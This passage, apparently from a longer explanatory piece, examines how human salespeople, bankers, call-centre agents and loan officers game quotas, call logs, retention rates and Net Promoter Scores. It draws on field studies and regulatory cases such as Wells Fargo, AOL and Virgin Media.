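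They tested whether people who were further ahead late in one quarter sold more in the first month of the next. That would happen if people who were ahead held orders back and people who were behind pulled orders forward from the next quarter. The relationship was tiny and statistically insignificant. People with no chance of making the quota also hold orders back, which could hide the pattern. But Steenburgh had looked separately at people near and far from quota and found no clear shifting in any group.

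In their full model, Chung and colleagues found that bonuses raised productivity among both strong and weak performers. Quarterly bonuses helped weak performers most, by keeping them on track to meet the annual quota. The model assumes that salespeople don't shift orders between periods, because the test had found no sign of it, so it would count any shifted orders as extra effort.

### Why the findings differ

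These studies conflict less than they seem to, because the software salespeople had far more to gain from changing the date of an order and far more power to do it. The 412 salespeople closed about 19 deals each over the seven years, so a single deal could move someone to a higher commission rate. They could also offer large discounts to persuade customers to change the date.

At the office equipment firm, a salesperson earned $1,500 for making a quarterly quota. Managers watched closely for shifted orders, according to Chung and colleagues. Many customers also seem to have bought when their own budgets allowed, since sales by the independent resellers peaked at the end of quarters too. A salesperson who asks such a customer to wait may lose the order.

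The researchers also measured different things. Steenburgh had data on monthly revenue but not discounts, so he could not have detected a discount that secured an order without changing the month it was placed. Larkin examined this kind of cost. A firm could therefore see no drop in revenue after its deadlines and still lose money on discounts given to meet them.

Bonuses probably raise effort mainly where salespeople have little control over price and date, and steep commission rates probably encourage them to game the timing of sales where they control both. A firm could test this by withdrawing the right to discount from a random half of its sales force and recording prices and closing dates. Researchers have already run field experiments on other parts of sales pay, including a switch from bonuses to commission. *The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives* (Pierce,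 Rees-Jones and Blank, 2020) reports one on prepaid bonuses at 294 car dealerships, and *The Effects of Quota Frequency on Sales Force Performance* (Chung and Narayandas, 2017) reports one on how often quotas fall due.

### Managers with quotas of their own

Close supervision may have kept salespeople at the office equipment firm from gaming the timing of sales, but sales managers usually have quotas too, based on their team's total sales. A manager who is slightly short of quota in November can gain from decisions that the firm would not want.

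A sales manager who needs a weak salesperson's remaining orders to make this year's quota will put off dismissing that person until the new year. In sales to businesses, a replacement typically takes six to twelve months to become productive, so a dismissal lowers this year's sales and raises later ones. The manager can also lower the salesperson's quota. Firms allow this when, for example, a territory has lost a big customer through no fault of the salesperson. But a lower quota also gives a salesperson who had given up a reason to try again, which immediately raises the manager's total sales.

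Benson tested whether sales managers adjust quotas and keep poor performers to help meet their own quotas. He used records from a company that runs sales-pay software for other firms, covering 7,492 managers and 61,092 of their subordinates at 244 firms between 2008 and 2011. He compared weak salespeople whose sales would decide whether their manager made quota with weak salespeople whose sales would not. He estimated that the managers' interest in their own quotas explained 13 to 15 percent of quota adjustments and of decisions to keep poor performers.

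Benson also found that both managers and salespeople beat their quotas by less than 5 percent nearly four times as often as they missed them by less than 5 percent. Honest last-minute effort would produce some of that imbalance. The comparison between subordinates is better evidence of gaming, because a manager's need for a few more orders to meet quota has nothing to do with whether a weak salesperson deserves to stay.

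### From gaming to fraud at Wells Fargo

Software salespeople need a customer's signature to close a deal, but Wells Fargo branch employees could open a bank account without one, and some did so on a large scale.

The *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) by Wells Fargo's independent directors describes how the bank's retail division set annual goals for the number of products it sold, such as current accounts, savings accounts and credit cards. The aim was *cross-selling*, or selling more products to existing customers. Executives passed the goals down to regions and branches, ranked staff against them, and tied pay and promotion to the results. They often knew the goals were out of reach, and called them "50/50 plans" because they expected only half of the regions to meet them.

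From 2003, the division also ran a campaign called "Jump into January", with higher daily targets. Bankers responded by waiting until January to open accounts that customers wanted in December. The bank also encouraged them to list friends and relatives as prospects, and some managers urged staff to sell products that customers did not need. Many of the resulting accounts stayed empty. The share of new accounts that received more than a token deposit fell from about 90 percent in 2005 to below 80 percent in 2012, and from 2008 onwards it was below average every January.

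An account that a relative agrees to but never uses is a worthless sale, though the record of it is true. Some Wells Fargo employees also opened accounts without asking the customer, and so recorded sales that had never happened. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau found in its 2016 order against the bank that some employees even moved customers' money into the new accounts for long enough to earn sales credit. Deposits had been a useful sign that a customer wanted an account, and these transfers made unwanted accounts look wanted. The Los Angeles Times' *Wells Fargo sales practices report* puts the number of unauthorised accounts at up to 2.1 million.

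Impossible goals help explain why bankers went from gaming to fraud. Once they had run out of willing customers and obliging relatives, they had to either invent sales or miss the goal and risk being fired. According to the directors, employees who broke the rules mostly blamed this pressure rather than the bonuses. Allegations and dismissals rose as the goals became harder, peaked in late 2013, and fell after the bank slowed the growth of its goals. The bank also began to police sales more closely at about that time, so the change in goals may not fully explain the decline.

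The bank dismissed about 5,300 employees for sales violations between January 2011 and March 2016. The directors concluded that it had usually done so without asking why the employees had broken the rules. According to a Republican staff report for the House Committee on Financial Services, an internal investigation had found a rise in sales manipulation as far back as 2004. In May 2015, managers told the board's risk committee of only 230 dismissals. The board learned the full number in September 2016, when the bank agreed to pay $185 million to settle with two federal regulators and the Los Angeles City Attorney.

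Senior executives also lost money. John Stumpf, the chief executive, resigned and gave up or had to repay about $69 million. The board fired Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the retail division, and four of her senior colleagues for cause, and Tolstedt forfeited about $66 million. The directors judged themselves less harshly, mainly criticizing their own slowness to act. American Banker's *Report that cleared Wells Fargo board of misconduct gets a second look* later revealed that the law firm behind their investigation was also defending them in a shareholder lawsuit over the scandal. That is a reason to doubt the lenient verdict on the board, but it gives little reason to doubt the findings about the sales goals, which the directors had no obvious interest in exaggerating.

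In September 2016, Wells Fargo announced that it would end product sales goals in its branches, and in January 2017 it began to base incentive pay on customer service. In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing until it improved its governance and controls, and lifted that limit only in June 2025. Tolstedt pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination and received three years' probation in 2023.

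## What happens when sales calls are counted?

Firms count calls and meetings partly because sales results come late and depend on luck. When several people help win a customer, the firm also may not know who earned the sale, but it can still count each person's calls.

In 1987 the marketing researchers Erin Anderson and Richard Oliver distinguished two ways to control a sales force. Under *outcome control*, a firm pays for results and lets salespeople choose their own methods. Under *behaviour control*, managers decide how people should sell, supervise them closely and judge them by inputs such as calls made, hours worked and product knowledge. Behaviour control suits a firm that wants its staff to build relationships that lead to later sales, but it takes up managers' time and depends more on their judgement.

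The evidence on which works better is thin. Kim (2022) reports in a doctoral thesis, *Essays on Sales Management*, that surveys link behaviour control to more motivated and committed salespeople, but have mixed results on performance. Most of these surveys rely on the opinions of sales managers and executives.

Counting sales calls is an easy form of behaviour control. The manager learns how many calls a representative logged, but not whether the representative called the right people or had anything useful to tell them. If representatives keep the log themselves, the manager also has to trust that the calls took place.

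### Doctor visits at a drug company

In *Bonuses Versus Commissions*, Kishore, Rao and colleagues (2013) studied a drug company in an emerging economy. Its salespeople visited pharmacies to take orders, which counted towards their pay immediately. They also visited doctors to explain the company's drugs and leave free samples. Even if a doctor then prescribed the drug, the pharmacist could legally supply an equivalent brand, and the company could not trace a sale back to the doctor who prompted it.

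The company could not pay for the results of doctor visits, so it counted the visits. Salespeople reported them every day, and managers checked a random sample by phoning or visiting the doctors and pharmacies named. Each territory had to make at least 80 percent of the doctor visits expected of it in a quarter, or about 7.5 per salesperson per day. A territory that fell short usually lost a fraction of its incentive pay for the quarter, so this penalty did not affect people who had earned no incentive pay.

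In October 2008 the researchers persuaded the company to change its pay plan. They had monthly data on 458 territories from April 2007 to March 2010, more than 14,000 observations. The old plan paid a bonus of about 2.5 percent of the quota to territories that met it. The new plan set a quota 30 percent lower and paid a commission of 8.33 percent on sales above it. If the old quota was $100,000, a territory that sold exactly that much would earn about $2,500 under either plan. A territory that sold $80,000 would earn nothing under the old plan and about $830 under the new one, and a territory that sold $120,000 would earn $2,500 and about $4,170, respectively.

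Kishore and colleagues estimate that the new plan raised sales per salesperson by 23.9 percent, with the largest gains in the least productive territories. The size of this effect is uncertain. Average quarterly sales per salesperson rose by only about 10 percent, in a market that had been growing at least that fast every year. The 23.9 percent estimate adjusts for quotas, team sizes, territories and calendar months. But every territory switched plans in October 2008, so no calendar adjustment can separate the plan's effect from the effects of anything else that changed that month.

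The evidence on timing games is stronger, because it comes from comparing months under the same plan. Under the bonus plan, territories that had met their quota early sold about 34 percent less than usual in the last month of the quarter and 36 percent more in the month after. Salespeople also held back in territories that had sold less than a third of their quota by the last month, where sales were 27 percent lower and then 18 percent higher. Under the commission plan, territories past their quota sold more in the last month, and sales did not dip afterwards. Pharmacies placed small, frequent orders, and salespeople could negotiate prices and credit within limits. This fits the earlier studies, where timing games appeared when salespeople controlled prices and dates.

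The new plan also changed whom the salespeople visited. The last four rows of the table cover only salespeople who reached their quota.

| Reported visits per day | Doctors | Pharmacies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus plan, everyone | 10.08 | 4.92 | 15.00 |
| Commission plan, everyone | 7.93 | 6.74 | 14.67 |
| Bonus plan, before reaching quota | 8.02 | 6.30 | 14.32 |
| Bonus plan, after reaching quota | 12.98 | 3.37 | 16.35 |
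| Commission plan, before reaching quota | 8.50 | 6.27 | 14.77 |
| Commission plan, after reaching quota | 6.86 | 8.45 | 15.31 |

Doctor visits fell by 21 percent, but total visits fell by only 2 percent. A manager who counted all visits together would have seen almost no change.

The multitask model predicts this shift towards the paid task. Once salespeople on the bonus plan had met their quota, further orders that quarter earned them nothing, so they lost no pay by visiting doctors. On the commission plan, every further order paid 8.33 percent, and salespeople turned to pharmacies instead. Their 6.86 doctor visits a day were below the required rate, but the minimum applied to the whole quarter, and they had made more visits earlier.

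Kishore and colleagues see this as an advantage of bonuses for firms whose salespeople have important unpaid tasks. But only 14 percent of salespeople met their quarterly quota under the bonus plan, so few had this free time. Most of the overall difference came from salespeople who never reached their quota. They reported 10.10 doctor visits a day under the bonus plan and 7.91 under the commission plan. Those who earned the bonus had made only 8.02 visits a day before reaching their quota, close to the minimum, and neglecting doctors may have helped them reach it.

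It is also unclear how much the neglect hurt the company. Doctor visits had no detectable effect on sales in the same month. The company believed that visits increased sales later, but the study did not measure this.

### How far can a firm trust the log?

The salespeople reported these visits themselves, and Kishore and colleagues give no results from the managers' spot checks, so some of the counts just above the minimum may include visits that never happened. Invented visits are a less likely explanation for the rise to 12.98 a day, because those salespeople were already above the minimum and had no need to exaggerate.

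Flory, Leibbrandt and List (2016), in *The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors*, tested how often people falsify a call log. They hired 81 people in Chicago for one shift each to phone potential donors to a charity. Every call list alternated two strangers with one recent donor. Callers had to phone everyone in order and tick a box for the result, such as "no answer" or "wrong number". About 7 percent of calls to recent donors brought a pledge, compared with 0.6 percent of calls to strangers, so callers could raise more by skipping the strangers. The researchers later checked the ticked boxes against the phones' dialling records, and callers had no reason to expect this check.

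One group earned a flat $12 an hour. In a second group, callers competed in pairs for pledges. Each earned $8 an hour, and the winner of each pair earned another $8 an hour. A third group had the same contest but received an unexpected rise in basic pay to $16 an hour. The number of callers who logged at least one call to a stranger whose number they had never dialled was:

- 8 of 16 on flat pay
- 15 of 16 in the contest
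- 22 of 32 in the contest with higher basic pay

The difference between the first two groups is unlikely to be due to chance, but the evidence that higher basic pay reduced false entries is weaker. The groups were small, and people were counted if they made even one false entry. Flory and colleagues accept that some false entries by people on flat pay may have been honest mistakes.

None of these callers earned anything for the number of calls they logged. The contest rewarded pledges, and the false entries hid that callers were neglecting the strangers the charity also wanted them to reach. The drug company's salespeople had a similar reason to skip doctors and report the visits anyway, although they knew a manager might check.

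Some false entries also harmed colleagues. If a caller ticked "no answer" for a stranger, the number went back on the list for someone on a later shift, who in the contest was a rival. In the contest, 63 percent of callers ticked "no answer" for a stranger without dialling, compared with 31 percent on flat pay, though with so few callers this difference could be due to chance. Callers could also have sabotaged their rivals by crossing off past donors they had not phoned, but they almost never did. Flory and colleagues think moral scruples held them back.

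### More calls or better calls?

Even an accurate log of sales calls doesn't measure their quality. The first chapter of Kim's thesis is an attempt to separate quality from quantity, using two years of records on 180 salespeople at a generic drug company in Turkey. They made about 15 calls a day, mostly five- to ten-minute visits to doctors, on routes they planned each month with their managers. They earned a salary, bonuses for meeting quarterly and annual quotas, and a commission on sales above the annual quota.

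In Kim's model, a salesperson's monthly sales depend on the following sum:

log(sales) = goodwill + 0.010 × daily calls + call quality + 0.748 × promotions + ability + luck

Goodwill is the remaining effect of earlier calls, about a quarter of which carries over from one month to the next. Promotions are the free products the company gives to pharmacies, measured as a share of sales. One more call a day raises monthly sales by about 1 percent.

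The company recorded the number of calls, but nobody observed their quality, so Kim infers it from sales. Salespeople have the most reason to make an effort when they are close to a quota. If two of them are equally close and make the same number of calls, but one tends to sell more, Kim attributes the difference to better calls. "Quality" therefore means any unseen effort that raises sales, whether or not the conversations with doctors improve.

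Kim then simulated what would happen if the company required more calls or paid larger bonuses. The two policies below would raise the company's pay bill by almost the same amount.

| Simulated change | Sales | Calls per day | Call quality | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Require three more calls a day | +1.29% | +2.20 | −2.4% | +6.8% |
| Raise the annual bonus by 12.75% | +1.34% | +0.06 | +10.0% | +6.8% |

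The requirement adds only 2.2 calls a day because some salespeople would have made extra calls anyway. The larger bonus barely changes the number of calls, but it raises sales slightly more than the requirement does. A manager who looked only at the call log would conclude that the bonus had failed.

The policies also affect weak and strong salespeople differently. Requiring three more calls raises sales by 1.9 percent among the weakest group but only 0.6 percent among the strongest. The larger bonus raises sales by 0.9 percent among the weakest and 2.2 percent among the strongest. Stronger salespeople respond to the call requirement by putting less effort into each call. The weakest put in slightly more, because the extra calls give them a chance of meeting a quota they would otherwise have given up on.

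These results probably overstate the benefit of the call requirement. Kim estimated the value of a call from a period when pay depended on sales, so salespeople had little reason to make useless calls. If the company began to enforce a higher number, they might fill the day with whichever doctors were quickest to see, and an extra call would then be worth less than 1 percent of sales. Goodhart saw the same problem when the Bank of England relied on its estimates of the demand for money. The simulation also assumes that salespeople actually make every required call, and it leaves out the cost of checking.

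Monitoring one part of a job can also affect the parts that nobody monitors. In *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring*, researchers hired students to identify euro coins and checked some students' work for mistakes. The checks improved quality only when the penalties were harsh, but they made the students much less punctual whatever the penalty. A small experiment with temporary workers is weak evidence about a permanent sales force, but it suggests that a firm that starts counting calls should watch for changes in the rest of the job.

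### Call centres

A call centre's phone system records when each call starts and ends, so managers don't have to rely on staff to report their own calls. Common measures include *average handling time*, which is how long staff spend on each call on average, and the share of calls they answer. Some centres also set targets for the share of customers staff talk out of cancelling.

In ZNetwork's *your call to customer service can make or break my paycheck*, a call-centre worker describes a bonus of several hundred dollars a month that depends partly on handling time. One long call with a customer who needs a lot of help can ruin the day's average. This is one person's account, and it doesn't measure how staff respond to the pressure.

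Brown, Gans and colleagues (2005), in *Statistical Analysis of a Telephone Call Center*, analysed every call made in 1999 to an Israeli bank's call centre, where at most 13 regular agents worked at a time. From January to October, 7 percent of the calls that agents took lasted less than ten seconds. The centre's manager found that most of these calls were short because agents hung up on customers to get extra rest. The bank took steps to stop this in October, and the share fell to 2 percent in November and December.

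Brown and colleagues add that this behaviour is not uncommon and often results from rewarding agents for short calls or for the number of calls they handle. This is a general observation, and they do not report how the bank paid its agents. The drop from 7 to 2 percent is good evidence that agents were hanging up on customers, but not that a pay plan caused it.

Hanging up on customers can improve an agent's figures. Suppose an agent spends four minutes on each of 20 calls and hangs up on two more customers after five seconds. The average handling time falls from 240 seconds to about 219, and the number of calls handled rises from 20 to 22, although the agent has helped nobody faster and left two customers without help. If those customers ring back and get through, the centre will record two answered calls for each of them. This is gaming rather than fraud because the phone records are accurate.

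The share of calls answered has the same weakness. At the Israeli bank, about 80 percent of the callers who asked for an agent were recorded as reaching one, and the rest gave up waiting. But the records count a caller as served even if the agent immediately hung up. If hang-ups account for the five-point difference in very short calls, the true share for most of the year was roughly 76 percent.

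The result also depends on which calls the centre includes. The bank received about 1.2 million calls that year, of which 750,000 ended in its automated system and 450,000 led to a request for an agent. Agents therefore served 80 percent of those who asked for them but only 30 percent of all callers. The higher figure is fair if the callers who didn't ask for an agent got what they needed from the automated system, as most of the bank's customers apparently did. But a public phone line could raise its answer rate by making the option to speak to someone harder to find. Callers who gave up in the menu would not be counted, so the rate would improve even if staff helped fewer people.

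Time limits can also be gamed. If a centre aims to answer calls within 20 seconds, answering someone who has already waited 21 seconds no longer helps it meet the target. The centre can improve its figure by leaving that person on hold and answering newer callers first.

Some call centres also penalise staff for transferring calls, to encourage them to solve problems themselves. *The Gatekeeper's Dilemma* reports an online experiment in which participants acted as call-centre agents. They earned a bonus for each request they resolved, and some paid a penalty for each one they transferred. The incentives worked well on the whole, but participants facing the penalty transferred too few requests. A centre with such a penalty could report fewer transfers while some customers spent longer with an agent who couldn't help them.

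## How are retention and satisfaction figures gamed?

Retention is closer to what a subscription firm wants than the number of calls its staff make, because a customer who renews has paid again. But staff can raise retention by keeping customers who are not worth keeping, or by making it so hard to leave that people give up. Firms also calculate retention in several ways, some of which hide losses that others reveal.

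*Customer retention* is the share of customers who stay, regardless of how much they pay. Gross and net revenue retention measure the revenue kept from existing customers instead. A renewal may come a year after the work that secured it, so firms also watch for earlier signs. A *health score* combines factors such as log-ins, support requests and the account manager's opinion to estimate how likely a customer is to renew. The *Net Promoter Score* summarises customers' survey answers about how likely they are to recommend the firm.

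A customer-success manager might earn a salary, a bonus for reaching a gross retention target, and a smaller bonus for customer survey results. Mixed plans like this are common in sales. Byungyeon Kim cites a survey of 400 sales organisations in which more than 88 percent paid staff on two or more measures, with account retention and customer satisfaction among the most common.

The arithmetic of retention applies to any subscription firm, but the evidence of gaming here comes from call-centre agents, loan officers and front-line service staff, whose jobs are similar to those of customer-success managers. It shows what such measures can lead people to do, but not how often customer-success managers do the same.

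### What the arithmetic allows

Suppose a software firm has 100 customers who each pay $10,000 a year, and ten of them want to leave. The staff offer those ten a 90 percent discount, and eight accept.

| What the staff do | Customer retention | Gross revenue retention | Net revenue retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let all ten leave | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Keep eight at a 90% discount | 98% | 90.8% | 90.8% |
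| Keep eight at the discount and sell the others $100,000 of extras | 98% | 90.8% | 100.8% |

The discount raises customer retention by eight points but gross revenue retention by less than one. If each customer costs $2,000 a year to serve, the firm loses $1,000 a year on each of the eight extra customers it keeps. Staff would still be rewarded for keeping them if their bonus depended on the number of customers kept, but would get almost nothing if it depended on gross revenue retention. The discount could still make sense if the customers are having one bad year and later return to full price, so the firm needs to check what they pay at the next renewal.

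Extra sales can hide both departures and discounts. The firm in the last row has lost more than 9 percent of its existing revenue but reports net retention above 100 percent. It can keep doing so every year until the remaining customers have all the extras they want. Gross retention would show the losses from the start, unless staff can relabel them. If a customer cuts a $10,000 subscription to $6,000 and buys a $4,000 training package, the firm loses $4,000 of recurring revenue. A manager can hide that loss by recording the package as part of the subscription.

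Longer contracts postpone the loss. Suppose the ten unhappy customers instead sign for three years at a 20 percent discount. Gross retention falls to 98 percent in the first year, stays at 100 percent for the next two if nobody else leaves, and drops to about 92 percent when the ten leave. The firm collects $240,000 it would otherwise have lost, so its owners may be happy with the deal. But for three years they can't see from the figures that a tenth of the customers dislike the product, and by the time those customers leave, the manager who signed them may have moved to another job.

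Staff can also delay recording a cancellation without changing the contract. A manager who receives one on 20 March can leave the account marked "in negotiation" until April, much as salespeople shift the timing of orders. Or the manager can change which accounts count. If the manager labels four of the ten departing customers "too small to manage" and drops them from the calculation, customer retention is 90 out of 96, or about 94 percent. Some exclusions are fair, since nobody in customer success can save a customer that has gone bankrupt. Exclusions are open to gaming when the person whose bonus depends on the figure also decides which ones apply.

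Health scores are even easier to influence. If the score includes log-ins, a manager can send customers a weekly report that they must log in to read, which increases activity without making the software more useful to them. The manager can also raise their own rating of the customer if that is part of the score.

### Staff paid to stop cancellations

AOL, an internet provider with more than 21 million American subscribers in 2005, paid call-centre agents bonuses to "save" customers who rang to cancel. AOL's *Petition to Reopen Proceedings and Modify Order* (2009), sent to the Federal Trade Commission, includes a 2005 settlement with New York's attorney general that describes the scheme. Agents had to save at least 48 percent of callers in 2002, and at least 49 percent from August 2004. Those who fell short got no bonus and could miss out on promotion. A staff guide gave the example of "Johnny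 Saver", who earned a $3,115 bonus for a month with 655 saves that lasted 24 hours and 320 that lasted 90 days.

Customers complained that AOL kept billing them after they had cancelled. The attorney general found that the company's practices had probably contributed to this, and AOL's own checks on random calls confirmed that some agents had not honoured cancellations. An agent who recorded such a customer as saved was falsifying a record, which is fraud rather than gaming. The 90-day count, which appears to guard against worthless saves, would not have caught all of these cases, because a customer who thinks an account is closed may not notice the charges for months.

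AOL settled without admitting that it had broken the law. It paid $1.25 million, dropped the minimum save rate, and agreed to have an independent company confirm each save with the customer and to pay agents bonuses only on confirmed saves. A January 2004 FTC order had relied on a weaker check, a letter confirming that the customer had agreed to stay, with a cancellation form on the back. AOL itself later argued that customers could easily disregard the letter and had to pay the postage to return the form. In 2007 the company agreed to a further $3 million settlement with 48 states and the District of Columbia, announced in the Arizona Attorney General's *Terry Goddard Announces $3 Million Settlement with America Online* (2007).

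An agent can also raise their save rate by keeping failures out of the count, and confirming saves does not prevent this. Suppose an agent saves 45 of 100 callers. If the agent hands a supervisor ten callers who are determined to cancel, and those calls no longer count, the agent has saved 45 of 90 and the rate rises to 50 percent.

The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, and Other Relief* (2022) alleges similar gaming at Vonage, an internet phone company that rewarded agents for their save rate. Some agents passed cancellations to a supervisor instead of processing them. The FTC alleges that Vonage itself called this "gaming the save rate". The company also required agents to ask several probing questions and make at least two offers, and disciplined those who did not. If the allegations are right, Vonage was willing to let agents wear customers down, even though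 it objected to their gaming the save rate.

Ofcom's *Investigation into Virgin Media Limited’s conditions and procedures for contract termination* (2026) gives the fullest account of such a scheme. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, fined the broadband company £28 million for how it treated customers who tried to leave between January 2022 and September 2024. Virgin Media split its retention agents into two tiers and let only the second tier process a cancellation, so customers on 1.2 million calls had to ask twice. Ofcom found that the agents' commission scheme effectively rewarded them for obstructing customers. Agents cut callers off, left them on hold, transferred them to departments that could not help, or failed to enter the cancellation.

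Ofcom received 1,881 complaints about difficulty cancelling and linked at least 649 of them to these practices. The most common report, made at least 344 times, was that the line went dead while the caller was speaking to an agent. Ofcom concluded that the practices probably affected millions of calls. That estimate is less certain than the complaint figures because it relies partly on calls that ended without a recorded result, and some of those callers may just have wanted to think about an offer.

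Virgin Media monitored its agents but mostly checked the wrong things. Ofcom found 526 relevant instances of coaching or feedback. Two thirds concerned the use of hold, and almost all of those were about whether the agent had updated the customer every 180 seconds. An agent could therefore leave someone on hold for no good reason and still pass the check by coming back every three minutes. On 4,750 occasions, an agent failed the same relevant check three or more times within three months. Company policy called for a formal improvement plan in such cases, yet Virgin Media could document only ten relevant formal actions. These figures somewhat overstate the gap, because new staff were exempt, one plan could cover several failures, and a contractor had relaxed the rule for its own agents.

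Complaints about difficulty leaving Virgin Media fell by 89 percent between 2023 and 2025, according to ISPreview's *Ofcom Hit Virgin Media UK with £28m Fine for Preventing Contract Cancellations* (2026). The company had changed its commission scheme, training and monitoring by then. But in September 2024 the industry also introduced a system that lets customers switch provider without contacting the old one, and most departing customers now use it. The fall in complaints therefore doesn't show how much the new commission scheme helped.

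Customer-success managers would find some of these tricks difficult, because business customers usually cancel in writing and their accounts departments will notice an invoice for software they have cancelled. Delaying a cancellation is more plausible, since many software contracts renew automatically unless the customer gives notice by a certain date. A manager who takes two weeks to answer a question about cancelling may secure another year's revenue, though the customer will probably leave the following year with a worse opinion of the firm.

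### Loan officers who know their customers

Retention also depends on which customers a firm signs. Loan officers at microfinance banks, which make small loans to people with little access to ordinary banks, often find the borrowers and then look after them until they repay, so their work is closer to customer success than call-centre work is.

Minkyung Kim, Sudhir and colleagues (2019), in *When Salespeople Manage Customer Relationships*, linked loans and repayments at one such bank to the officers responsible. Northwest Education's *Are Sales Incentives Really Worth the Profits to the Company?* describes what appears to be the same data, covering 461 loan officers at a Mexican bank over 14 months and about 130,000 loans. The bank paid officers both for making new loans (*acquisition*) and for keeping borrowers repaying (*maintenance*).

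The officers knew things about borrowers that the bank did not, and could use that knowledge to turn down risky applicants. Suppose an officer earns $30 for a new loan and loses $50 of later maintenance pay if the borrower defaults. An ordinary applicant has a 20 percent chance of default, so the loan is worth $20 to the officer on average. The officer has heard that another applicant already owes money to many neighbors, and puts the chance of default at 70 percent. The officer would lose $5 on average by making that loan, so turns it down. Without the maintenance pay, both loans are worth $30 to the officer, who has no reason to mention the debts.

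Kim and colleagues found in the data that acquisition pay led officers to bring in worse borrowers, and that maintenance pay reduced the problem because officers expected bad loans to hurt them later. Without maintenance pay, the harm from bad borrowers would have outweighed the benefit of the extra loans. Moving officers to different customers also helped the bank. The new officers knew less about the customers and were worse at getting them to keep up repayments, but the benefit of better borrower selection outweighed this loss.

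In many software firms, salespeople, or "hunters", win customers and customer-success staff, or "farmers", keep them. Kim, Sudhir and Uetake (2022), in *A Structural Model of a Multitasking Salesforce*, simulated a similar division at a microfinance bank whose loan officers did both jobs. In the simulation, the damage from bad borrowers outweighed the efficiency gained by specialising. The gain arose because, by their estimates, some officers were better at making loans and others at collecting them. Farmers also used what they knew about customers to collect more, but hunters used such knowledge to sign bad borrowers.

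A salesperson who hands each new customer to a colleague has a similar reason to sign firms that the software does not suit. The customer-success manager then gets the blame when those firms leave, and may offer discounts to keep them. It is uncertain how far the lending result applies to software sales. A lender that picks a bad borrower can lose the whole loan, while a software firm loses only what it spent on winning and serving the customer. The researchers also simulated the division of labour and did not observe a bank that tried it.

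Maintenance pay can also backfire by giving staff a reason to keep customers who should move on. *Loan Officers Impede Graduation from Microfinance* describes a Chilean lender that offered its better borrowers larger and more flexible loans if their loan officer endorsed them. The lender paid officers according to the size of their portfolio and its repayment record, so an officer who endorsed a good borrower lost pay. When the researchers changed the pay of 243 officers, the officers endorsed more borrowers, and those borrowers repaid better and expanded their businesses more than the ones endorsed earlier. The officers had evidently been withholding endorsements from their best borrowers. A customer-success manager has the same reason not to mention that an account has outgrown its plan if the account would then move to a team for larger clients.

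### When one result multiplies another

The second chapter of Byungyeon Kim's thesis is about how a firm should combine several measures in one bonus. It uses 7,300 monthly records for 672 salespeople at a large microfinance lender in Mexico, from February to December 2016. Each salesperson looked after about 115 clients and had four tasks: win new clients (acquisition), get existing ones to take another loan (retention), sell them insurance (cross-selling), and keep down the share of loans in arrears (which Kim calls monetisation). The lender itself decided who received a loan, so they had less opportunity to bring in bad borrowers than the officers in the 2022 model.

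The lender added up the pay for the first three tasks and multiplied the total by a factor that depended on arrears:

bonus = (acquisition + retention + cross-selling) × arrears factor

At first, the factor was 1.2 if no more than 2 percent of loans were late, 1 up to 3.5 percent, 0.7 up to 5 percent, 0.5 up to 6 percent, and 0.1 beyond that. Kim fitted a model of how salespeople divide their effort and simulated a year under different rates. The results are monthly averages per salesperson, except for the bonus.

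| Simulated change | Net new clients | Renewals | Insurance sales | Late loans | Annual bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.45 | 5.49 | 8.51 | 4.48% | $1,976 |
| $5 more per new client | 2.94 | 5.23 | 8.41 | 4.25% | $2,394 |
| $5 more per renewal | 1.25 | 5.70 | 8.52 | 4.00% | $2,323 |
| $5 more per insurance sale | 0.98 | 5.29 | 10.70 | 3.98% | $2,413 |
| Arrears factor 25% stronger | 3.52 | 5.71 | 8.37 | 3.83% | $3,069 |

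When a lender adds together the pay for different tasks, those tasks compete for the salesperson's time. Paying more for new clients brings in more of them but reduces renewals, as the multitask model predicts. Arrears improve in every row because the arrears factor applies to the whole bonus, so a larger bonus gives the salesperson more reason to keep arrears low. A firm can therefore also promote one task by paying less for another. In the simulation, cutting the payment for each renewal by $5 brought in 0.40 more new clients a month and saved $167 a year per salesperson, though renewals fell.

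Some effects take time to appear. Kim also simulated two years with an extra $10 for each new client. Renewals dropped at first, but eventually rose above their original level as salespeople built up more clients with loans to renew. Insurance sales fell further behind over time. A three-month test would have misled the lender about both renewals and insurance sales.

Multiplying is supposed to stop people from neglecting a task, because a bad result on one reduces the pay for all. But one bad result can also remove most of the reward for the other tasks. Suppose a salesperson with 100 loans has earned $300 from the three added tasks. With six loans late, the bonus is $150. With seven late, it is $30, and a new client who would normally add $40 adds only $4. A salesperson who cannot get arrears back down, perhaps because a local factory has closed, has little reason to do any of the other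 work that month. Kim warns that a badly set target in a multiplied part can demotivate people across all their tasks. Kim inferred this from simulations in which a stronger factor improved most of the other results, and did not observe a plan that failed this way. In the 2022 model, multiplying made hunters specialise less than adding did, but it reduced the performance of farmers.

In June 2016 the lender went further and made the pay for new clients depend on renewals. A salesperson might have five new clients, two insurance sales that meet the quota, 3 percent of loans late and four loans due for renewal. Under the earlier plan, renewing three of the four loans instead of two raised the month's bonus from $238 to $258. Under the new plan, it raised the bonus from $164 to $552, so the salesperson could give the third customer $100 to renew and still keep $288 of the increase. Kim does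 not report any such payments.

A software firm that multiplied a renewal bonus by a satisfaction score would create similar jumps. One angry reply from a large customer could wipe out most of a quarter's bonus, so the manager would have a strong reason to keep the survey from that customer.

### Asking customers for a ten

The Net Promoter Score is based on a single question, which asks customers how likely they are to recommend the firm to a friend, on a scale from zero to ten. Those who answer 9 or 10 are called promoters, those at 7 or 8 passives, and the rest detractors. The score is the percentage of promoters minus the percentage of detractors. Fred Reichheld, a consultant at Bain & Company, introduced it in 2003. *Net Promoter 3.0* (2021), which he wrote with two colleagues for Harvard Business Review, reports that two thirds of the thousand largest American companies were using it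 by 2021.

The cut-offs mean that staff gain much more from improving some customers' ratings than others'. Persuading someone to give a 9 instead of an 8 adds a promoter, while moving a furious customer from a zero to a 6 takes far more work and leaves the score unchanged.

Choosing who answers works better than either. Suppose 50 of 100 customers are promoters, 20 are passives and 30 are detractors, for a score of 20. If staff keep 20 of the detractors off the survey list, the firm hears from 50 promoters, 20 passives and 10 detractors, and the score rises to 50 although no customer has changed their mind.

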